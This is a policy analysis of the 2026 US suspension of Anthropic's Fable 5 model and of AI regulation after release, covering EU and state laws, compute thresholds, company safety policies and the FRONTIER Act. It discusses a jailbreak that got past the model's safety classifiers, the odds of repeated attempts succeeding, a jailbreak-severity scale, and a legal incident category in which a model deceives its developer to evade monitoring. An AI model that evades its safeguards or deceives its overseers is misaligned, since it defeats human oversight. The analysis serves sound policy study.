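Anthropic tested this by giving the same work to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass had not exposed the hacking skill that set Mythos 5 apart.

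Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf while preparing to sell shares to the public, so they need outside support. Some came from Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, who organised an open letter from security experts against the order. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that there was no evidence that Amazon had got anything from Fable 5 that GPT-5.5 could not provide. The government has not published a test that contradicts this.

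But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and it doesn't rule out that someone could extend a modest jailbreak into a worse one. An official reading Amazon's report on June 12 could reasonably have wondered what a determined attacker would get from the same starting point.

Anthropic fixed this with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover unreported techniques. Even with the reported one, if 1% of attempts got through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might detect the blocked attempts.

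The repair also made the model less useful. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. At launch, the safeguards had interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic did not say how much the new classifier raised that share, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justified the extra interruptions.

Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has summarised CAISI's view fairly, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had apparently prompted its order.

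### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
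| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at level 0. Amazon's finding would apparently be level 0 for this reason, based on Anthropic's test results.

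The score can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else would have been severe. Today the same output would score zero, because every scanner detects it.

This makes sense for a single jailbreak, since an attacker gains little from information that is already widely available. Over several years, it could go wrong in the same way as the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL hip. Each new model raises the level of "existing tools", so the next model's jailbreaks look milder, even if the tools available to criminals are getting more dangerous. The scale is also a draft by companies that sell or host these models. A government could use it to judge how serious a finding is, but it doesn't specify when a model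 should come off the market.

### The case for acting fast

The government has only partly explained the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that the letter had not gone through the interdepartmental review that an ordinary licence application gets, and that it did not have to.

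Public facts still support a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic had described models of this class as a significant risk without safeguards, and had kept the first one from the public for that reason. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had supplied the legal argument against itself by describing its product as a weapon. A large and technically competent company then told officials that the safeguards had a flaw, and officials could not know at once how serious it was. Few customers had come to depend on a model that was three days old, so suspending it then would probably be less disruptive than suspending it later.

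Suppose an official thought there was a 2% chance that attackers could widen the hole and do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $200 million, which could justify taking the model offline for a few days. But if tests over the weekend lowered the official's estimate to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $10 million, and keeping the model offline would be much harder to defend. So this argument supports the letter of June 12 better than it supports keeping the controls on Fable 5 for 18 days. Anthropic had shared its main objection, that other models could do the same things, on the first evening.

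The suspension had drawbacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow flaw, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country which depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight".

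The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have complied by selling Fable 5 only to Americans, without fixing the jailbreak.

### No standard and no appeal

Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Much of the outside criticism made the same argument. Stamos compared the order with the grounding of a Boeing aircraft. Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

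The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI but thought the suspension was in some ways worse, because the FDA has to give technical reasons that companies can challenge, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private and the public learned of the alleged flaw from the press. Just Security objected that the department had not explained why it singled out Anthropic or what would satisfy the department, and suggested that it publish guidance on the threat and the remedy.

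The secrecy mattered more because the government had already clashed with Anthropic, which received the letter. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and the Pentagon later declared it a "supply chain risk". Some observers therefore suspected that the suspension was punishment. Nothing public proves that, and Amazon's report gave officials a real finding to worry about. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was honest or vindictive.

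The legal basis was doubtful too. People who send Fable 5 a question receive an answer but never the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, though the *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument weak. A customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

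### How the government handled later releases

The next case was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly but released on June 26 to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". After CAISI tested the model further, the administration gave what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) calls a green light, and OpenAI released it generally on July 9.

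The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the two episodes together amount to licensing without a law. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the government now decides in secret which models may be released, when, and who gets them first. Rinehart, writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls this an "ad hoc licensing regime".

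The GPT-5.6 case supports this claim better than the Anthropic case. Anthropic released its model without seeking permission, and the model was later suspended. OpenAI held its model back, let officials approve the first customers, and launched once those officials agreed. OpenAI had been talking to the administration since before June 12, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so fear of the same treatment doesn't explain all of its cooperation. But Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary route.

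The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but kept it secret. On August 4, it showed the details to more than a dozen companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, and that officials said they would not test open-weight ones for now. This leaves a large gap, because the Chinese company Z.ai had put the weights of GLM 5.2 online four days after the Anthropic order, and Stamos rated that model only slightly behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks.

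Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria. In September, a coalition from the left and right asked it to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Small developers had a particular grievance because their largest competitors had read the rules and they had not. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

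The administration then added promises from the companies about how they run themselves. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes the commitment as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In October, the president's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and later gave them until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

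Little is public about how officials reviewed particular models after GPT-5.6. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in December that one of the new bills in Congress would in effect formalise the current approach by requiring approval before release. Both descriptions may be accurate, but because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check how many models officials delayed or why.

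### Which parts of a regime were missing

The six parts that a regulator needs after saying yes were in this state when the letter arrived:

| Part | Position on June 12 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Test results and Anthropic's launch post, but no agreed limit on jailbreaks |
| Conditions | None set by the government |
| Trigger | None in writing |
| Detection | Amazon's testing, which happened to reach officials |
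| Reopening power | Export law, on a disputed reading |
| Remedy | A licence requirement that in practice shut the model down |

There were no conditions or trigger, and Anthropic and officials had not agreed on a baseline. Anthropic's launch post had said that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and within days Amazon found what looks like one. Fable 5 was performing as the post described. Officials may have expected a stricter standard, but they had not written one down.

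Detection was quick, partly by luck. Amazon had the skill to test the model and a chief executive the White House would listen to. A graduate student with the same finding might have sent it to Anthropic and heard nothing for weeks. Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks and promised to tell the government about significant ones, so the response to the next discovery depends less on who makes it.

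The June 30 terms finally set some conditions, but as Lutnick described them, they contain no numbers or deadlines. EcoHealth's grant had a precise tenfold limit, and the two sides still argued for years about whether an experiment had exceeded it. A promise to "proactively detect and address security risks" leaves far more room for argument.

The suspension took effect quickly, but it allowed no partial restriction and came with no stated conditions for lifting it. A better classifier and a set of promises finally resolved the matter, and a regulator with more options could have demanded both while the model stayed online with tighter filters. ARI proposes emergency orders that take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Under that rule, the order on Fable 5 would have expired on the evening of Monday, June 15, unless the Commerce Department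 had been ready to show a judge its evidence of imminent and severe harm.

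## What AI laws and company policies require after release

When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, the European Union and California already had laws on frontier models. Both laws impose duties on developers after they release a model, but neither requires them to get permission first. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Most leading developers also have safety policies, and California can now fine large developers for breaking their own policies. Under nearly all these rules, the developer is the first to judge whether a model has changed enough to matter.

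### The European Union's risk reports

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state's.

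The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back online.

The Act gives little detail about retesting. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have good reason to believe the explanation no longer holds.

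This is close to the nuclear industry's test, because it compares the model with its safety case rather than with a list of changes. A more capable checkpoint could require an update, and so could a serious jailbreak or a new tool that customers connect to the model. When the developer changes the model itself, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other causes, it has a "reasonable" time to finish.

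The Code also requires a developer to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nobody has raised a concern. The developer can skip an update in some cases, for example if a stronger model will replace the current one within a month.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

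The Commission can demand documents about a model already on sale and test the model itself. It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Sometimes a customer, not the original developer, changes the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the customer as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This clear threshold lets small firms tell whether fine-tuning a model has made them legally its provider. But the Commission accepted that few modifications would reach the threshold at first.

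The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. This exception works much like the FDA's change control plans for devices, but no one has experience with it yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems like the hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

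### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025), and is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law both take effect on January 1, 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the overhaul of the RAISE Act as aligning it with California's law. Illinois's law is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), though the audits don't begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

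All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They put extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, but smaller ones only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A smaller developer's report would not have to mention that its model had become much better at designing viruses.

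The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies, so one company could count every new checkpoint while another counted only new product names. A company using the second test might never have reported the newer version of Mythos Preview, which was better at hacking but kept the old name. New York's financial regulator, which will enforce the RAISE Act, can write rules that might settle the question in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill would give the Commerce Department the same job.

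An AI developer in California can publish its report and release the model at the same time, so officials may first learn of the change from the developer's website. By contrast, a drug company making a moderate change to an approved drug must give the FDA 30 days to object.

The laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains access to the model's weights, and this causes death or injury
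- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 hurt nobody, so Anthropic would not have had to report it to California. A near miss can be just as informative as an accident, but the laws don't require companies to report most near misses.

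California requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and New York's law is similar. This standard is clearer than the federal policy on dangerous pathogens, because a company can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate until it is certain. All three states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

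The states also collect some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months by default, but California lets developers choose another "reasonable schedule". California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. These protections may matter more than the summaries, because employees could know about a worrying model long before any official does.

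| | EU, including the Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a new or updated report | The case for the model's safety no longer holds, or six months pass | A substantial modification | A substantial modification | A substantial modification |
| Who decides at first | The developer | The developer | The developer, under any rules the regulator writes | The developer, with a yearly audit from 2028 |
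| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No | No |

The last row shows the biggest difference. California legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to CSIS, the shutdown clause was among the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has one. A California official who became convinced that a model was dangerous could share incident reports with the federal government, and the attorney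 general could sue if the developer had broken the law, but SB 53 would offer no remedy if it hadn't.

The fines are also small for large developers. A large developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that. In California and Illinois, the main penalty clause doesn't apply to smaller developers, even though they must also publish reports.

### A small fine-tuning run with a large effect

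To check the compute rules, suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and someone then fine-tunes it on virology papers with another 10^24. The fine-tuning adds about 1% to the training compute and brings the total to 9.1 × 10^25.

In the EU, the model was already far above 10^25 operations, so its developer had the full set of duties from the start. If the developer did the fine-tuning, it would have to consider whether its risk report was still valid. If a customer did it, the customer would become a provider only after using more than 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 times what this fine-tuning used. The customer would have no duties under this rule even if the model could now guide a novice through making a virus. The original developer might still have to update its report, but with an open-weight model it would probably never learn of the fine-tuning.

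California's law would not apply to the model before or after the change. The law counts a developer's own fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, which sensibly stops companies from splitting one long training run into several short ones, but the total here is still only 9.1 × 10^25. Ten rounds of this fine-tuning would bring it to exactly 10^26, and the eleventh would make the model a frontier model, even if that round did nothing more than improve its French.

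California's law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A customer who fine-tunes a model would therefore apparently not qualify, however much the fine-tuning changed the model, unless the customer itself used more than 10^26 operations.

Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain shows how much capability these rules can miss. If the fine-tuning improved the model's performance in virology as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, the model would perform in that field like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26 operations. That is well above California's threshold, but the threshold applies only to the operations the developer actually used.

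### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

This problem has already arisen. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, quotes Anthropic as adding that many "used considerably less" and reports that the figure includes the later stages of training.

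So California's frontier AI law doesn't count most of these models as frontier models. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases or modifies one, and the law encourages the company to report incidents involving them but doesn't require it. Anthropic already publishes long documents about its models, so readers may not notice a difference. A more secretive company with equally efficient methods could release a similar model and publish nothing.

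The threshold may still cover the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. He supposes that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 and that methods have since become three times as efficient. A developer could then match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, which is at the threshold, and any further gain in efficiency would put a model of that strength outside the law's coverage. These numbers are guesses, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. That secrecy is also a weakness of the threshold, since outsiders can't tell which models the law covers.

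Legislators had good reasons to choose compute. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can't know how dangerous the model will be. A compute threshold is also simple, and it exempts university laboratories and small companies without requiring tests of their models. California's legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so their law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The legislature would have to pass any change.

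Anthropic wants a lower threshold for training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient. Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about two years of those gains.

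McCandlish also said that July's attack on Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. In California, lowering the threshold alone would probably not have changed that. The attack apparently killed or injured no one, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The draft federal bill would drop the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

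Another option is to measure what the training achieved. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Developers would agree on limits on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss would capture gains in efficiency, because a better method lowers it even if the compute stays the same.

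Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss. This loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, when models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two checkpoints that differ only in that stage would have the same pretraining loss, even if one were much better at hacking. A limit on loss could therefore slow the development of new models but would not detect most of the ways an existing model becomes more dangerous. Detecting those changes requires testing the model again.

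### When developers test again

Developers made their own rules for retesting before any of these laws existed. The first versions set numerical thresholds, mostly based on "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, so they accounted for efficiency gains better than the state laws do.

| Developer | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements (2023) | Six months instead of three (2024), then a public risk report every three to six months (2026) |
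| OpenAI | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other times (2023) | For new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how people can use a model (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Aim to test after a sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | "Regularly", and when a model shows an exceptional jump in ability (2025) |

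Anthropic said it had doubled the interval between tests to avoid rushed, lower-quality ones. That is a fair reason, because a rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. But six months is a long time when, at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the hacking tasks that the best models can complete would become about 2.4 times as long between tests.

OpenAI's later rule is vaguer than its first one, but it improves on it by also applying when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model or publishes the weights, even if the model hasn't changed. A rule based only on compute would miss both cases. Because the later rule is vague, someone at OpenAI has to decide what counts as unexpectedly large or major, often shortly before a planned launch.

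### Weaker promises

The companies have also loosened what they promise to do if a test goes badly. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

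Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections alone. In return, it promised more openness, including the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

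OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its policy now lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 policy that its decision to follow its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

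The argument about competitors has some merit. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, withdrawing one company's model does little for safety. A modest promise that a company will keep is worth more than a stronger one it would break under pressure. A company can also slow down without having promised to. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has put off a large training run until January 2027.

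But if each developer's promise depends on the others keeping theirs, one careless company can free them all from their promises. A company is also most likely to rewrite a commitment when keeping it is about to hurt its business, which is when the public needs it most. The companies' reasons therefore support a rule that binds all of them at once more than they support letting each company decide for itself.

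The state laws don't supply such a rule. California's legislature made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework at any time without anyone's agreement, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic changed its policy eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. Illinois's auditors will face the same limit from 2028. They will check whether a developer has followed its framework, so a company that weakens its promises will make the audit easier to pass.

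## Proposed licences, stop orders and inspectors for AI developers

Several bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. One would make companies get government approval before releasing an advanced model, another would put government inspectors inside AI companies, and all of them would let officials block a model they consider too dangerous. Drafters of such bills must choose whether to regulate particular models or the companies that build them.

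### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law about dangerous models needs some way to identify them before they do harm. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that nobody has found a good one, and mainly criticises the use of training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and maths but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models like it also do better with more time to think about each question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year fell below the same threshold, which strengthens the argument.

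Operations are also hard to count. Companies use one model to write practice problems for another, so a law has to specify whether the computation used to write them counts towards the second model's total. When a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, someone has to decide whether the repeated part counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, its total may never stop growing. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a company could pick the method that keeps it just under the limit.

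Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. They expected this to cover five to ten American firms. The law would cover everything such a company builds, so nobody would have to decide whether the latest update counts as a new model. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly.

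Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers arise inside a company before it releases anything, or have little to do with any single model. An employee could steal a new training method, or someone could sabotage the systems that keep the company's AI agents under control. A regulator that only sees finished models would miss both. They also think regulation's main job for now is to help the public find out how serious the risks are, which is easier for someone who can watch the work in progress.

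One objection is that a spending threshold leaves small firms outside the law. Suppose the cost of matching a given model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would cost about $110 million to match two years later, so a start-up could match it while spending far less than a threshold set for the largest firms. This matters less if the largest firms' models were harmless two years earlier, but if those models could already help someone make a biological weapon, a small firm's equivalent would be just as dangerous.

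Rules for companies also become less effective when a model leaves the company. If a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger fine-tunes them to write malware, inspecting the developer's offices won't reveal it. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company rules are enough on their own, and they leave room for some requirements about models. That seems right, since a regulator that watches a company closely may be the first to spot a dangerous model, but it still needs the power to do something about it.

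### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have already let in outside evaluators. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the resident examiners whom US regulators station in the largest banks. In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

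The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within each group's agreed scope | Any records they ask for, by law |
| What they can publish | Their own reports | Their own reports | Almost nothing, since findings about a bank are confidential |
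| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions, with no veto | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays | Nothing from the examiners |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Their agency can issue binding orders |

The AI evaluators can publish their findings but can't make the company act on them, while bank examiners have nearly the opposite powers. Publication puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but redactions weaken that pressure, as they did with METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

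These arrangements are also voluntary, so the companies most worth inspecting may never agree to them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

Legal powers don't help if supervisors are slow to use them. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, clearly outgrowing its old assessment. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Similarly, an AI company could train its next model with a weakness that an evaluator had reported months earlier.

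### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a different kind of control over OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI began as a charity, and the two states could have sued to stop it from turning its business into a more conventional company. They agreed not to object if OpenAI met several conditions.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and can appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the charity's board can also demand protective measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but not on the company's.

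The committee's power doesn't depend on a count of operations or a list of dangerous abilities, so it can't go out of date in the way California's threshold has. But it relies on the judgement of a few people who oversee the company from within. The states can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the conditions, but enforcement would depend on proving a motive, as with Live Nation's promise not to retaliate against venues. It would be hard to show in court that a director who approved a risky launch had been thinking about the share price. The conditions also bind only one developer, which had to ask for the states' cooperation because of its unusual history.

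### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to the whole industry. A group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but the July text is worth examining in detail because it addresses many of the problems that the Fable 5 suspension exposed.

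The July bill mixes the two approaches. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties then grow with its size:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, follow a published safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
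| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would be in neither. Such a company is plausible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions SSI, an AI start-up reportedly worth $32 billion whose website had about 320 words.

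The compute threshold is a bigger problem because a new under secretary of commerce could raise it by regulation but not lower it. That made sense if legislators expected computing to get cheaper and bring harmless models within the law's reach. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests the threshold is now too high, and only Congress could lower it.

### Permission, changes and testing

Registration is a little like a licence in that a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the company only has to file information about itself and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing to register it. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is negligible for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

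A developer must publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification" to a model, but it can release the changed model at the same time. The bill defines such a modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. This definition covers changes that give more people access to a model's abilities but may miss changes in the abilities themselves. If the same customers had received the newer version of Mythos Preview in the same way, Anthropic could have argued that its deployment had not changed. The under secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria, which could close this gap.

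For very large developers, the outside assessors would be a better check. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not soften it first. If new information, new abilities or changes to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the assessors would have to say so within seven days of reaching that conclusion. This is the bill's most direct response to dangers that emerge after approval, because it applies whether the model changed, the world changed or somebody noticed a danger that was already there.

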